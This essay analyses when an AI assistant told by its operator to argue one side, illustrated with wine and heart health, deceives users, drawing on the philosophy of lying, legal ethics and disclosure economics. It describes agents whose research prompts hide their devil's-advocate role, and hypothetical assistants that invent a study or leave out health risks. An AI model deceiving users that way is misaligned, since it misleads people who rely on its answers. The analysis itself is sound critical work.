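# When an AI assistant that argues only one side is not deceiving its users

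## What a one-sided assistant does and how it could mislead

A one-sided assistant is an AI assistant instructed to argue for one position rather than weigh the evidence evenly. A debating student might practise against one, a company might use one as a devil's advocate in team discussions, and a campaign or trade body might put one on its website to make its case. Such assistants can run on the same large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) as the general-purpose chatbots that people consult for a fair answer.

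One reader may therefore take a sentence such as "a glass of wine a day protects the heart" as part of a debating exercise, while another takes the same sentence as medical information. The first knows that the assistant is leaving out another side. The second thinks they are reading the assistant's own assessment, and is mistaken about that even if every study the assistant cites is real.

### Instructions the user does not see

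Three parties influence what an assistant writes. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains the model. An operator, the business or person who deploys the model in a product, gives it standing instructions (OpenAI's documents call this party the "developer"). The user types questions and reads the replies. The operator and user may be the same person, as when a programmer builds a chatbot for private use, and in that case the user knows the instructions.

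The operator's standing instructions, called a system prompt, are mostly ordinary prose that the model receives before the user's first message. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, describe the system prompt as the layer of text that fixes an assistant's identity, tools, output format and rules for refusing. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on bias from system prompts, the operator's prompt tells the model to "provide healthy recipes", and the user asks "What should I cook?" The user gets a healthy recipe and may never learn that the operator narrowed the choice. When the operator's instructions conflict with the user's, the model normally follows the operator's. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, imagine a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Mario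 and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach; the model refuses. The company that trained the model also sets limits that operators cannot lift.

An instruction to take sides can be a very small part of a system prompt. Patsakis and colleagues collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 vendors. The prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, and a rough automatic classifier labeled only about 3 percent of the words in the whole collection as identity or persona. One line could be enough to turn an adviser into an advocate, and an operator can add it at any time without retraining the model. Neumann and colleagues document that xAI rewrote one of the prompts for its chatbot Grok several times within a week in July 2025. The company deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if the model could substantiate them, added a similar line three days later,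 and then told the model to answer from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI.

Users usually cannot read the developer's instructions. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), most providers keep their system prompts confidential and many tell the model to refuse requests for them, partly to protect proprietary information, block attacks on the prompt and preserve safety rules. Some companies publish their prompts, and some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure in specific contexts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that users may not know a developer's messages exist and may have different goals from the developer.

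*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, also tells Claude to assume that the user may not be able to see the operator's instructions. If the operator wants its prompt kept confidential, Claude should still tell a user who asks that the prompt exists. That user then knows about the hidden instructions, but not that they assign a side. Neumann and colleagues raise the related worry that users may attribute behaviour to the model's own character when a particular prompt produced it.

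### Sincere and performative assertion

A sincere assertion is a statement that the speaker presents as their own belief. An assertion is performative when the speaker and listener both understand that the speaker is not presenting it as their own view. An actor who confesses to murder on stage makes a performative assertion, and so does a teacher who says "let me put the flat-earther's case" and then argues it.

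Askell and colleagues use these terms and apply Claude's honesty norms only to sincere assertions. If a user asks for counterarguments or a persuasive essay, Claude can write things that don't match its considered views without lying, though it might add a caveat. Similarly, they say Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that Claude is explaining the card's meaning within tarot, and the user can still ask whether tarot works.

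People disagree about whether a language model believes anything. Distinguishing performative assertions from ordinary answers is still useful, because an assistant that gives an ordinary answer invites the user to rely on it as a best estimate of the facts, whether or not the model believes it. With a performative assertion, the assistant invites less of that reliance, or none.

A one-sided assistant's claims are performative because of the frame, the shared understanding that the assistant is arguing an assigned side. The user has to know which side it is arguing and that someone assigned that side, rather than the assistant choosing it based on the evidence, so a vague sense of bias is not enough. The understanding also has to be shared. If a user privately suspects a website's chatbot of bias while the chatbot presents itself as neutral, the suspicion may protect the user, but the chatbot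 is still presenting advocacy as a neutral assessment.

When a user asks for a persuasive essay, the request itself supplies the frame. An operator's instruction does not. The operator knows about the instruction and the model has it as input, but the person reading the reply may know nothing of it. By the definition above, the assistant's claims are then not performative towards that person, however clearly the operator understands them as advocacy. (Whether they amount to lies is a further question, on which philosophers' definitions of lying differ.)

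### One instruction in three products

Suppose an operator gives an assistant a standing instruction to make the strongest case that moderate drinking protects the heart and to leave the other side to others. Piano and Marcus (2025), in *Top Things to Know*, a summary of an American Heart Association scientific statement, call the evidence on one or two drinks a day mixed. Some observational studies, which compare people who already drink different amounts, suggest a benefit for coronary artery disease. Mendelian randomization studies, which use genetic differences that influence how much people drink, have not found a clear protective effect. This method makes their results less likely to be distorted by other differences between drinkers and non-drinkers.

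In the full statement, *Alcohol Use and Cardiovascular Disease*, Piano, Marcus and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence on low intake as suggesting somewhere between no risk and a possible reduction in risk, and warn that most of the research is observational and prone to bias. Both advocates and opponents of moderate drinking can therefore find real support in it.

Now put the assistant in three different products.

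The first is a debate-practice app. A student preparing for a competition picks the motion, takes the sceptical side and assigns the assistant to argue that moderate drinking protects the heart. The app turns that choice into the assistant's standing instruction. The student set this up a minute ago and wants to hear the best case an opponent could make.

Another is a devil's advocate that an employer has switched on in a team's chat software to challenge the prevailing opinion. The team is drafting advice to staff about alcohol and has nearly agreed to say that no amount of it helps the heart. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) gives reasons for assigning this job to a machine: people can struggle to argue points they don't believe, and colleagues may come to dislike the person who always disagrees. Some of the team read the employer's announcement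 about the tool, but others joined after it went out.

The last example is a wine producers' association whose website has a page where visitors can ask about wine and health. The page carries the association's logo and a label stating that an AI writes the answers, but it doesn't mention the instruction to argue only one side. A visitor with high blood pressure asks whether a glass with dinner is a good idea. The visitor may well guess that the association favors wine, but still not know that the assistant is instructed to leave out the other side.

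The workplace tool is the hardest of these to classify, and the classification depends heavily on the details of its instructions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), researchers instruct such an agent to identify the applicant a group currently favours and give strong reasons for a rival. The prompt forbids the agent to fabricate the applicants' attributes, but it also includes the line "Do not include what type of intervention it is", so the agent's messages will not announce that it is playing devil's advocate.

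*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for an agent that joins the chat of a group choosing a supplier. The agent is supposed to show agreement with the others first, then gently present its "own opinion" or ask a question. Whoever runs such a tool can explain the agent's role to the group separately, but if nobody does, its messages will look sincere.

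### Four ways to mislead

The assistant that argues for moderate drinking could mislead its users in four ways:

1. It could make a false statement of fact, for example that genetic studies have confirmed the protective effect.
2. It could invent evidence, such as a twelve-year trial of 9,000 nurses that nobody ever ran.
3. It could select true evidence to favour one side, citing the encouraging observational studies and leaving out the genetic ones.
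4. It could give a false impression of having weighed the matter, by writing "on balance, the research favours a daily glass", or just by answering in the tone it would use for the boiling point of water.

Invented evidence is a kind of false statement, but it deserves a separate entry because it is harder to check. A user can check a false claim about genetic studies against the studies, whereas the invented nurses' trial gives the user an apparent reason to believe the conclusion and nothing to check it against. Some vaguer claims come close to invented evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) classifies misleading text from language models, and its categories include "weasel words" such as "many experts say" and unverified claims that a model states confidently without support. Both would be useful to an assistant arguing for one side.

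An assistant can make a strongly one-sided case by selecting evidence, without saying anything false. In Harvard Health Publishing's *Alcohol and heart health*, Ken Mukamal, who co-wrote the American Heart Association's statement, says that within current limits for moderate drinking there is "no evidence that amount of alcohol will raise your risk" of the most common forms of heart disease. The assistant can quote that accurately and add that some studies suggest light to moderate drinking may protect against heart failure, which Piano and Marcus also report.

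It can then omit two other points in their summary: two or more drinks a day can raise blood pressure, and randomized trial data link heavy drinking, "such as 10 or more drinks per week", to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Ten drinks a week is fewer than two a day, so the assistant is omitting evidence about an amount it defends as moderate. The website visitor with high blood pressure could read only true sentences and come away with a less accurate idea of the risk than before. Askell and colleagues list selective emphasis and technically true statements among the ways to create a false impression.

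The frame works best at preventing the false impression that the assistant weighed both sides. The debate student assigned the side, so the student can take even a phrase like "on balance" as part of the performance and has no reason to think that the assistant balanced anything.

Selection is less clear. The student knows that the assistant is leaving things out, and asked it to, but may not know what is missing or how much it matters. A student who has read around the subject can fill in the genetic studies, while a team member who hasn't may only be able to discount the argument by some vague amount. So the frame perhaps excuses selection, to an extent that depends on what the listener can work out about the missing part.

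Telling users which side the assistant is on does not obviously excuse false statements or invented evidence. It does not help the student see that the nurses' trial never happened. The student may cite the trial in the competition, and the team may include it in the staff advice, because people who practise against an advocate or listen to one ordinarily expect the argument to use real material. The ban on fabrication in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* fits that expectation.

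Users can also agree to hear falsehoods, which is different from agreeing to hear one side. An app could slip fake statistics into the argument for the student to catch, and a student who knew the rules would have no complaint. Similarly, Askell and colleagues hold that Claude does not violate its honesty norms when it lies because a user asked it to. But the operator of such an app would have to make clear that some of the statistics may be fake.

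The wine producers' website doesn't tell visitors that its assistant argues only one side, so they can only guess at the association's interests. Nothing on the site excuses even the assistant's selection of points for one side, or the impression that it is even-handed.

One-sided speech about a factual dispute might not be deceptive if the user knows that the assistant has a side and that someone else chose it. But the user might also need to know roughly how the assistant picks its evidence, or that its facts are real even though its conclusion was fixed in advance. The debate student seems to start with most of this knowledge, the website visitor with almost none, and the workplace team with some of it.

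Even if users understand at first that the assistant argues only one side, they may lose sight of this later, and new users may never be told. An hour into debate practice, a student might sincerely ask whether a parent who drinks every evening should cut down. A colleague who joined the team in March never saw the January announcement about how the assistant works. Months later, someone may remember a striking claim about wine and the heart but forget that it came from a debating app.

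## When arguing an assigned side counts as lying

Suppose the team drafting advice to staff about alcohol asks a colleague to play devil's advocate. She thinks alcohol only appears to protect the heart because the studies were badly designed, and everyone in the room knows she thinks so. Arguing her assigned side, she says, "Two drinks a day protect the heart." Few people would call her a liar, but philosophers disagree about why she isn't one, and their reasons matter when an AI assistant takes over her job.

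### Definitions of lying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out seventeen definitions of lying. The most widely accepted has four parts: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. If the colleague only wants to test the draft, she doesn't intend anyone to believe her, so she isn't lying by this definition. But devil's advocates sometimes argue to win, and if she hopes to convince the others of a claim she thinks is false, she meets all four conditions, even though they know it isn't her own view. The encyclopedia also counts an actor as lying if the actor speaks a line about life being too short, hoping the audience will think the actor really is dying.

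Bernard Williams and some other philosophers hold instead that a liar wants the listener to think the speaker believes the statement. The colleague can't be aiming at that, since the others know what she believes, so she isn't lying however hard she tries to persuade them. The two definitions therefore give different results for an open advocate who wants to convince people. Telling listeners about the assignment keeps them from misjudging what the speaker believes, but they may still end up with a false belief about wine.

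Some definitions of lying combine deception with a breach of trust. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that people assert something only if they think the listener is justified in taking them to believe it. The colleague doesn't think that, so she asserts nothing and therefore doesn't lie. Charles Fried treats an assertion as an implicit promise that the statement is true. Paul Faulkner holds that liars want their audience to accept a claim on their word, not because of independent evidence.

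These trust-based definitions apply differently to the colleague's conclusion and her evidence. She isn't asking the others to take her conclusion on trust, because she gives arguments for it that they can assess. But if she also cites the invented trial of nurses, they have only her word that it took place, and she expects them to trust her unless they agreed beforehand that the evidence might be fictional. Citing the trial can therefore be a lie even though arguing for the conclusion is not.

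Other philosophers don't require an intent to deceive, because some liars don't hope to fool anyone. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who denies cheating to a dean, knowing that the dean knows the truth but punishes only those who confess. Marsili's *You don't say!* (2017) likewise defines a lie as an insincere assertion, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive. On this approach, the colleague has to be doing something other than asserting to avoid lying. It isn't enough that she fools nobody, since the student doesn't fool the dean either.

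Carson would probably say that she is. His comparison is with two hardened negotiators who misstate their final price. Each knows the other does it, so neither guarantees that the figure is true. Roy Sorensen would be harder on her. He calls false statements in negotiation bald-faced lies, and he requires only that an assertion be something a person with access to nothing else might believe. "Two drinks a day protect the heart" easily meets that condition. Andreas Stokke's view is also a problem for her, because he thinks that to assert something is to propose that everyone accept it for the purposes of the conversation, and a devil's advocate may want the group to do roughly that. The encyclopedia's objection is that if acceptance can include going along with a pretence, it is too weak to make a statement an assertion.

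Aquinas counted every statement the speaker believes false as a lie, even in a joke. Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths. On his view, the colleague would not be lying if the team had agreed to the exercise.

Under most modern definitions, a person arguing an assigned side isn't lying as long as the others know what she is doing and she isn't trying to make anyone believe something she thinks is false, but she would be lying if she let newcomers think she was speaking for herself.

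An assistant may not have the kind of beliefs or intentions these definitions require. A person could still lie through it, as a customer can lie to a bank by typing false answers into its cash machine. The operator who wrote the instruction might be lying if they expect users to take the result as honest advice. But the operator never sees most of the sentences the assistant writes, and might believe many of them.

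A statement the speaker believes isn't a lie on most of these definitions, but it can still deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That's true, but she went out with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter. An assistant does something similar if it responds to the website visitor who has high blood pressure by accurately quoting a cardiologist on a different heart condition.

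Whether leaving evidence out is deceptive is more disputed. Chisholm and Feehan count keeping someone from acquiring a true belief as a kind of deception, while their critics reply that ignorance isn't the same as error. A visitor who never hears that alcohol can raise blood pressure is ignorant of that effect, but is mistaken if they conclude from the assistant's silence that it doesn't exist. People draw that conclusion when they think they are getting a full answer, and a user who knows the assistant is arguing a side has much less reason to draw it.

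### Shiffrin's suspended contexts

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, has a detailed account of when people may say what they don't believe. *Lying, Speech and Impersonal Harm* (Hatzis, 2019) quotes the definition of a lie from her book *Speech Matters*. A lie is an assertion that the speaker knows she doesn't believe, made in a context that, "objectively interpreted", presents it as true and as her belief. We can't see into each other's minds, so we depend on what people tell us to learn what they think. Shiffrin holds that a lie misuses this means of communication even when nobody believes the lie.

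Shiffrin calls settings where the presumption that people mean what they say justifiably lapses "justified suspended contexts". The setting must serve a valuable purpose that depends on lifting the presumption, and anyone must be able to find out that it has lapsed and why. Theatre, jokes, sarcasm and the courtesies between host and guest all qualify. In *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, a reply to critics, Shiffrin (2019) adds that these contexts have fairly definite boundaries and don't undermine the speaker's other commitments.

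The permission covers only what its justification supports. Philosophers have long discussed a murderer who comes to the door and asks where the intended victim is. Simpson (2015), reviewing *Speech Matters*, explains that Shiffrin allows a false answer, because a true one would assist the crime, but doesn't allow an elaborate performance in which the speaker pretends to be helping the murderer.

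Shiffrin can't require the listener to know at the time that the speaker may be insincere, since the murderer presumably doesn't. She requires public criteria that let a listener understand, "at the time or in retrospect", that insincerity in this setting doesn't count against the speaker's sincerity elsewhere. But a later explanation doesn't always satisfy her, so an operator can't assume it's enough for the assistant to argue first and explain afterwards. Psychologists commonly debrief the people they mislead in experiments, yet Shiffrin refuses to treat experiments as suspended contexts because she thinks such deception conflicts with a university's commitment to knowledge and open cooperation.

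Shiffrin also doesn't think that insincere speech is always acceptable when listeners know to expect it. The law lets advertisers make vague boasts they don't believe, known as puffery, and expects consumers to ignore them. Shiffrin objects that buyers gain nothing from this arrangement, because the boasts can only work by catching some of them off guard. She is especially troubled by letting the rating agency Standard & Poor's call its ratings objective and independent without believing it, when outsiders have no good way to check. So it wouldn't be enough for the wine producers' association to say that everyone knows trade bodies promote their products.

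Greene (2019), in *Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions?*, questions whether this framework suits institutions at all. Shiffrin exempts theatres, which are institutions, because of their purpose. Greene asks why other important institutional aims couldn't justify an exemption too, and doubts that insincerity necessarily undermines police work in gathering knowledge.

Shiffrin answers that they might, but that each institution needs its own argument. An important aim isn't enough, because lifting the presumption must also fit the institution's other aims and preserve the general expectation of truthfulness. An aim as large as catching criminals is a particular problem, because it could be a reason to lie in almost any conversation with an officer, so people couldn't tell when the officer was sincere. Police also explain the law to the public, and Shiffrin argues that lying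 undermines that work, even if that work is secondary to fighting crime.

An employer might have an assistant argue the other side to help a team make better decisions. That is a good aim, but it is as broad as catching criminals, since almost any message in the team's chat could serve it. If the assistant argues the other side only under a label such as "devil's advocate", the team can see where the exercise starts and stops. If it raises unlabeled objections in ordinary discussion, the team has a reason to doubt everything it writes, including meeting reminders.

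Hatzis thinks Shiffrin exempts too much. Her exceptions, such as those for etiquette, privacy and self-protection, cover a large part of social life. If trust has survived all this tolerated falsehood, it must be tougher than she believes. Simpson similarly finds her view too all-or-nothing, since most of us live in real community with people who sometimes deceive us.

Shiffrin tells Hatzis that a liar acts on a motive that makes it irrational to trust what liars say, whether or not people go on trusting them. She isn't predicting how much damage lies cause. That is a fair answer about the morality of lying, but it doesn't help much with the practical worry that people who hear an assistant argue one side one day will trust its ordinary advice too much or too little the next, because that depends on how people actually respond.

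### Applbaum and the courtroom lawyer

Lawyers argue assigned sides for a living, and legal ethicists have long disputed whether this makes lawyers liars. Arthur Applbaum had suggested that it does, since lawyers repeatedly try to get others to believe propositions, or accept arguments, that the lawyers themselves think are false. Lawyers objected that he had misdescribed their work. Applbaum (1998), in *Are Lawyers Liars?*, replies that the legal profession itself misdescribes that work.

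He criticizes what he calls the argument of redescription. He cites John Rawls and John Searle, who pointed out that some actions exist only because of the rules of a practice. A baseball player who steals second base isn't a thief, because "stealing" there names a move in the game. On this argument, a lawyer who argues for a client she thinks is guilty is likewise engaged in advocacy, and calling it deception is a mistake.

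Applbaum doesn't think an act's ordinary description stops applying just because a practice gives the act another one. He mentions the strappado, a torture by hoisting that had its own rules of procedure in Florence. Presumably nobody would say that those rules stopped it from being torture. He also distinguishes deception that aims to bend someone's will from the false beliefs that people create in art and play. Unlike a conjuror's audience, a jury has to reach a verdict.

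The legal profession does have rules against lying. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states have largely adopted with their own changes, include these limits:

- Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to make false statements of fact or law to a court, or to offer evidence they know to be false.
- Rule 3.4(e) forbids them, at trial, to give a personal opinion on whether a cause is just, a witness is credible or a defendant is guilty.
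- Rule 4.1 forbids them to make false statements of material fact or law to others, such as the opposing side in a negotiation.

Rule 8.4(c) also forbids dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation in general. Some readers told Applbaum that lying was therefore a bad example of what lawyers' roles permit. He answers that the detailed rules have already redefined dishonesty. Lawyers may offer evidence they reasonably believe is false, as long as they don't know it is. The official comment on Rule 4.1 explains that, by convention, people in a negotiation ordinarily don't treat estimates of value, or a party's stated intentions about settling, as statements of material fact. Applbaum asks why anyone would then bother to make them. (The 1998 rules banned only "material" false statements to courts. The association later removed that word from the ban in Rule 3.3, but not from Rule 4.1.)

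His question about negotiators also applies to advocacy websites. If an operator says nobody takes the assistant's claims seriously, it is hard to see why the operator pays for the assistant.

The best reply to Applbaum relies on ordinary facts about what the lawyer and the jury understand, not on renaming what the lawyer does. A lawyer who tells a jury "the evidence shows my client was at home" isn't presenting that as her own belief. Rule 3.4(e) forbids her to vouch for the client, and judges routinely instruct juries that lawyers' arguments are not evidence. She therefore isn't lying by Williams's definition, or by Chisholm and Feehan's. Likewise, the runner in the baseball case isn't a thief, whatever the rulebook calls the move, because nobody has lost any property.

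This reply clears the lawyer of insincere assertion, but Applbaum's charge was that lawyers try to make people believe things the lawyers think are false. That fits the traditional definition of lying, and even an advocate who is open about their role can be guilty of it. So lawyers also need to justify trying to win cases they think should lose.

The usual defence of lawyers who argue an assigned side is that vigorous argument on both sides produces more truth and justice in the long run. *Integrity and the Incongruities of Justice* (Zipursky, 2010) reviews a book by the legal scholar Daniel Markovits that rejects this defence. Markovits argues that a system would do better if lawyers could drop a case when they were about to subvert justice. He adds that the defence is implausible where the laws are flawed or some people can't get good lawyers, and that benefits to the system can't justify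 violating a particular person's rights. His own defence is that courts need people to accept their decisions as legitimate, and people are more likely to do so if someone has represented them loyally.

Markovits still says that lawyers have a professional duty to lie and cheat, and that they keep their integrity by redescribing this as fidelity to the client. Zipursky rejects this view. He agrees that lawyers must often act in ways that are far from displays of honesty, but not that they have to be liars. He also agrees that the best justification for partisanship is loyalty to clients and its contribution to the legitimacy of courts.

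Neither justification transfers easily to a one-sided assistant. The wine association isn't in a lawsuit that needs an authoritative ending, and a visitor to its website has no reason to accept the assistant's conclusion as legitimate. The argument from long-run truth depends on safeguards that a court has and a chatbot usually lacks. An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to bring up the genetic studies that the first lawyer left out. A judge enforces the rules and can tell jurors what to disregard, and everyone in the room knows who represents whom.

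The Model Rules require a lawyer to disclose more when no opponent is present. If only one side appears before a judge, for example to ask for an emergency order, Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to disclose all the material facts she knows that would help the judge make an informed decision, including those that hurt her client. A conversation between one user and one assistant is closer to that hearing than to a trial. A judge in an emergency hearing may not have time to look for the other side's arguments. A user can look for them elsewhere, but has a reason to do so only if she knows they are missing.

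In *What counts as a lie in and out of the courtroom?*, Weissman tested whether the setting changes what people count as a lie. Participants read stories in which someone said something technically true that implied something false. Weissman adapted the stories so that the speaker was a witness under oath, a politician giving a public address or a friend in casual conversation.

Some of the false suggestions came from wording that implies the same thing in almost any setting. For example, "some of the studies found harm" suggests that others didn't. On average, participants rated these suggestions exactly midway between a lie and not a lie. Other suggestions depended on the particular conversation, like the one in Mary's answer about Valentino, and participants didn't treat those as lies.

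When the falsehood lay in what a statement's words normally suggest, participants rated the statement as less of a lie if it came from a witness, despite the oath. Weissman connects this with courtroom standards that encourage people to interpret statements more literally. The experiment supports the idea that people adjust their standards of honesty to a setting they recognise. But it concerns witnesses rather than advocates, and someone who judges a statement to be less of a lie might still have been misled by it as a juror.

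### Whether public debate needs sincerity

A campaign's assistant takes part in public debate, where some philosophers think sincerity matters less than it does between friends. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman distinguishes the ideals of expressive sincerity and discursive integrity. Speakers have expressive sincerity if they think what they say, and discursive integrity if they take responsibility for it, by giving reasons for it or changing it when someone raises a good objection. Chrisman values both, but thinks political culture pays too much attention to sincerity and too little to integrity.

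He has three arguments. First, many theorists of democracy hold that majority decisions are legitimate partly because people deliberated first. If so, participants have to give and answer reasons, not just report their opinions. Second, people often have no definite belief about a complicated issue, so there may be no fact about whether they are sincere. Third, we can't simply take someone's word on a controversial question, because somebody else will say the opposite. We need to hear their reasons.

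The second argument is convenient for thinking about language models. If it is unclear whether a model believes anything, it is also unclear what it would mean for the model to be sincere. But people can check whether the model supports a claim and withdraws it when the evidence is against it.

Chrisman discusses a persistent devil's advocate who raises points they don't believe. They can be annoying, and their insincerity may sometimes be wrong. But good reasons may support the points, and considering them may help the group make a better decision. Things go wrong if the devil's advocate also refuses to justify or modify what they say.

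Shiffrin would object to relaxing the demand for sincerity too far. She thinks people need to be able to trust that their adversaries mean what they say, perhaps most of all during a conflict, because otherwise they can't end it by talking. Brian Carey, whom Chrisman cites, takes the intermediate view that people who publicly justify state coercion needn't personally endorse the reasons they offer, but should be honest about whether they believe them.

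Carey's rule is close to what an open advocate does. The assistant can give reasons that aren't its own assessment, as long as users know that. By Chrisman's standard, an instruction never to concede a point would suit a debate opponent, since the student wants resistance and nobody is deciding anything. The same instruction would be a defect in a workplace devil's advocate, which an operator could easily miss. If a team member produces the genetic studies, a devil's advocate that repeats its claim unchanged no longer helps the team decide.

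### Three conditions

These arguments suggest three conditions under which someone can argue an assigned side without deceiving the listener:

1. The listener knows that the speaker is arguing a side, which side it is, and that someone assigned it.
2. The listener can leave the frame and return to ordinary conversation.
3. A sincere question gets a straight answer.

The first condition is stricter than Shiffrin's public criteria, but her main reason for accepting a weaker one is the case of the murderer at the door, which doesn't resemble an ordinary user's situation. The other two conditions fit what she says about hospitality. Someone who has just cooked for friends may hear polite praise, but can make it clear that they want a frank opinion. Shiffrin thinks people can usually find out whether a conversation calls for tact or frankness by asking.

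A courtroom meets the third condition indirectly. Jurors can't ask the defence lawyer whether the client did it, and the lawyer couldn't properly tell them, but they can send a question to the judge. So the straight answer doesn't have to come from the advocate, as long as the listener can get it somewhere. An assistant can't answer a sincere question in character, but it could step out of its role, or say that it is arguing a side and direct the user to a neutral source.

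Being assigned a side does not permit an assistant to invent evidence, unless the listener has agreed to hear invented evidence. Even lawyers, who have wide latitude to argue one side, may not offer evidence they know to be false.

The debate-practice app does well because the student assigned the side and can end the round at any time. But suppose the student sincerely asks about a parent's drinking in the middle of a round. If the assistant treats the question as another move in the debate, it misleads the student about a matter of health, and the earlier set-up doesn't excuse that. To pass, the app has to let the assistant drop the role without waiting for the student to press a button. Applbaum's remark about play supports this: the round was harmless because nothing outside it depended on what the student believed.

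The workplace tool passes for employees who read the January announcement but fails for the colleague who joined in March, who may take its objections as its actual assessment. The employer may not have intended this. In *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, Shiffrin (2019) argues that philosophers should pay more attention to negligent deception, which can be wrong even where intentional deception about the same information would be permissible. An employer who tells only the people present on the first day seems negligent in this sense. Labeling each message would fix most of the problem.

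The tool's instructions could also make it fail the third condition. If they tell the assistant to present objections as its "own opinion", or not to reveal that it is playing devil's advocate, a team member who asks "Do you actually think the evidence supports this?" won't get a straight answer, even after an announcement to the whole staff.

The wine producers' website fails the first condition, because visitors don't know about the instruction. They can close the page, but that doesn't get them a frank answer. If the association added a notice saying that the assistant makes the industry's case and leaves the other side to others, the condition would hold for visitors who read it. Shiffrin's complaint about puffery would still apply if the notice were only an excuse to mislead the people who missed it. But some visitors may want to hear the industry's best case, argued from real studies,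 just as voters read a party's manifesto without expecting balance.

A visitor with high blood pressure who asks about having a drink with dinner isn't asking for the alcohol industry's case. The assistant would have to either mention that drinking can raise blood pressure or say plainly that it can't give a balanced answer and that the visitor should ask a doctor.

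## What a listener can infer from an advocate whose side is known

Suppose the wine producers' association adds the notice, and a visitor reads it before asking her question. She now knows that the association told the assistant to argue for moderate drinking. The assistant cites three real studies that found a benefit for the heart. To judge how far they should change her mind, she needs to know both the assistant's side and its selection rule, which is how an advocate chooses what evidence to show and what to leave out.

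### Three studies out of ten

A simplified case shows how much the rule matters. Suppose ten studies have tested whether moderate drinking protects the heart, and the listener knows there are ten. Each study has a 70 percent chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. The studies are independent, and the listener initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. The assistant cites only three studies, all of which support the claim.

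The listener updates her opinion by comparing how likely this message would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Since she started at 50 percent, her new probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two (a simple case of Bayes' rule).

A listener might treat the three studies as a random sample. The chance that three random studies all support the claim is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 if the claim is true, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 if it is false. Her new probability that the claim is true would then be 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.927, or about 93 percent.

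Now suppose she knows that the assistant shows three supporting studies whenever at least three exist, and never more than three. The message then tells her only that the ten include at least three supporting studies. If the claim is true, that is nearly certain, with a probability of 0.998. If the claim is false, she can work it out from the cases in which the assistant would fall short:

- No study supports the claim: 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028.
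- Exactly one does: 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ = 0.121.
- Exactly two do: 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ = 0.233, where 45 is the number of possible pairs.

These add up to 0.383 after rounding, so even a false claim has a 0.617 chance of having at least three supporting studies. Her new probability is 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.617) = 0.618, or about 62 percent.

Finally, suppose she knows that the assistant cites every supporting study. Three citations now mean that three studies support the claim and the other seven don't. There are 120 ways to pick three studies out of ten, so the probability of this result is 120 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁷ = 0.009 if the claim is true and 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ = 0.267 if it is false. Her new probability that the claim is true is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.267) = 0.033, or about 3 percent.

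So the same three citations, from an advocate on the same side, can leave a careful listener mildly in favour of the claim (62 percent) or nearly certain that it is false (3 percent). At 3 percent, she has learned as much as if she had read all ten studies. At 62 percent, she has learned much less, but she isn't deceived, because that is the right level of confidence given what she knows.

A listener who starts out thinking these two rules are equally likely for the assistant should end up at about 53 percent. That is much closer to 62 percent than to 3 percent because an assistant that showed everything would stop at exactly three only about one time in seven, so a message with exactly three suggests that the assistant has a quota.

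This calculation depends on the studies being real. If the assistant would invent studies whenever it found fewer than three, it would cite three whatever the truth was, and the listener should stay at 50 percent. The calculation also treats the studies as independent, which overstates the strength of the mostly observational research on alcohol, because ten studies with the same flaw provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

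### Why an advocate might reveal everything

If the listener expects to see every supporting study, the advocate does better to show them all, even though that lowers her confidence in the claim to 3 percent. If it showed only two, she would conclude that the other eight failed to support the claim, and her confidence would drop to 0.6 percent.

Economists call the general version of this argument unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie.

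A seller whose box holds 100 apples will label it to get the best price. Buyers can then infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 has a reason to label the box too. The same reasoning applies to 98 and each lower number, until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Similarly, if the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller can't gain by being vague, even with no competitors and no reputation to protect.

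Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Once the buyer's suspicions and the salesman's habits have adjusted to each other, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it.

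If this result held for a one-sided assistant, its bias would not harm a sufficiently suspicious user, but the result depends on strong assumptions. Buyers have to be able to check what the seller states. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Buyers also have to know what the seller could have disclosed and assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out.

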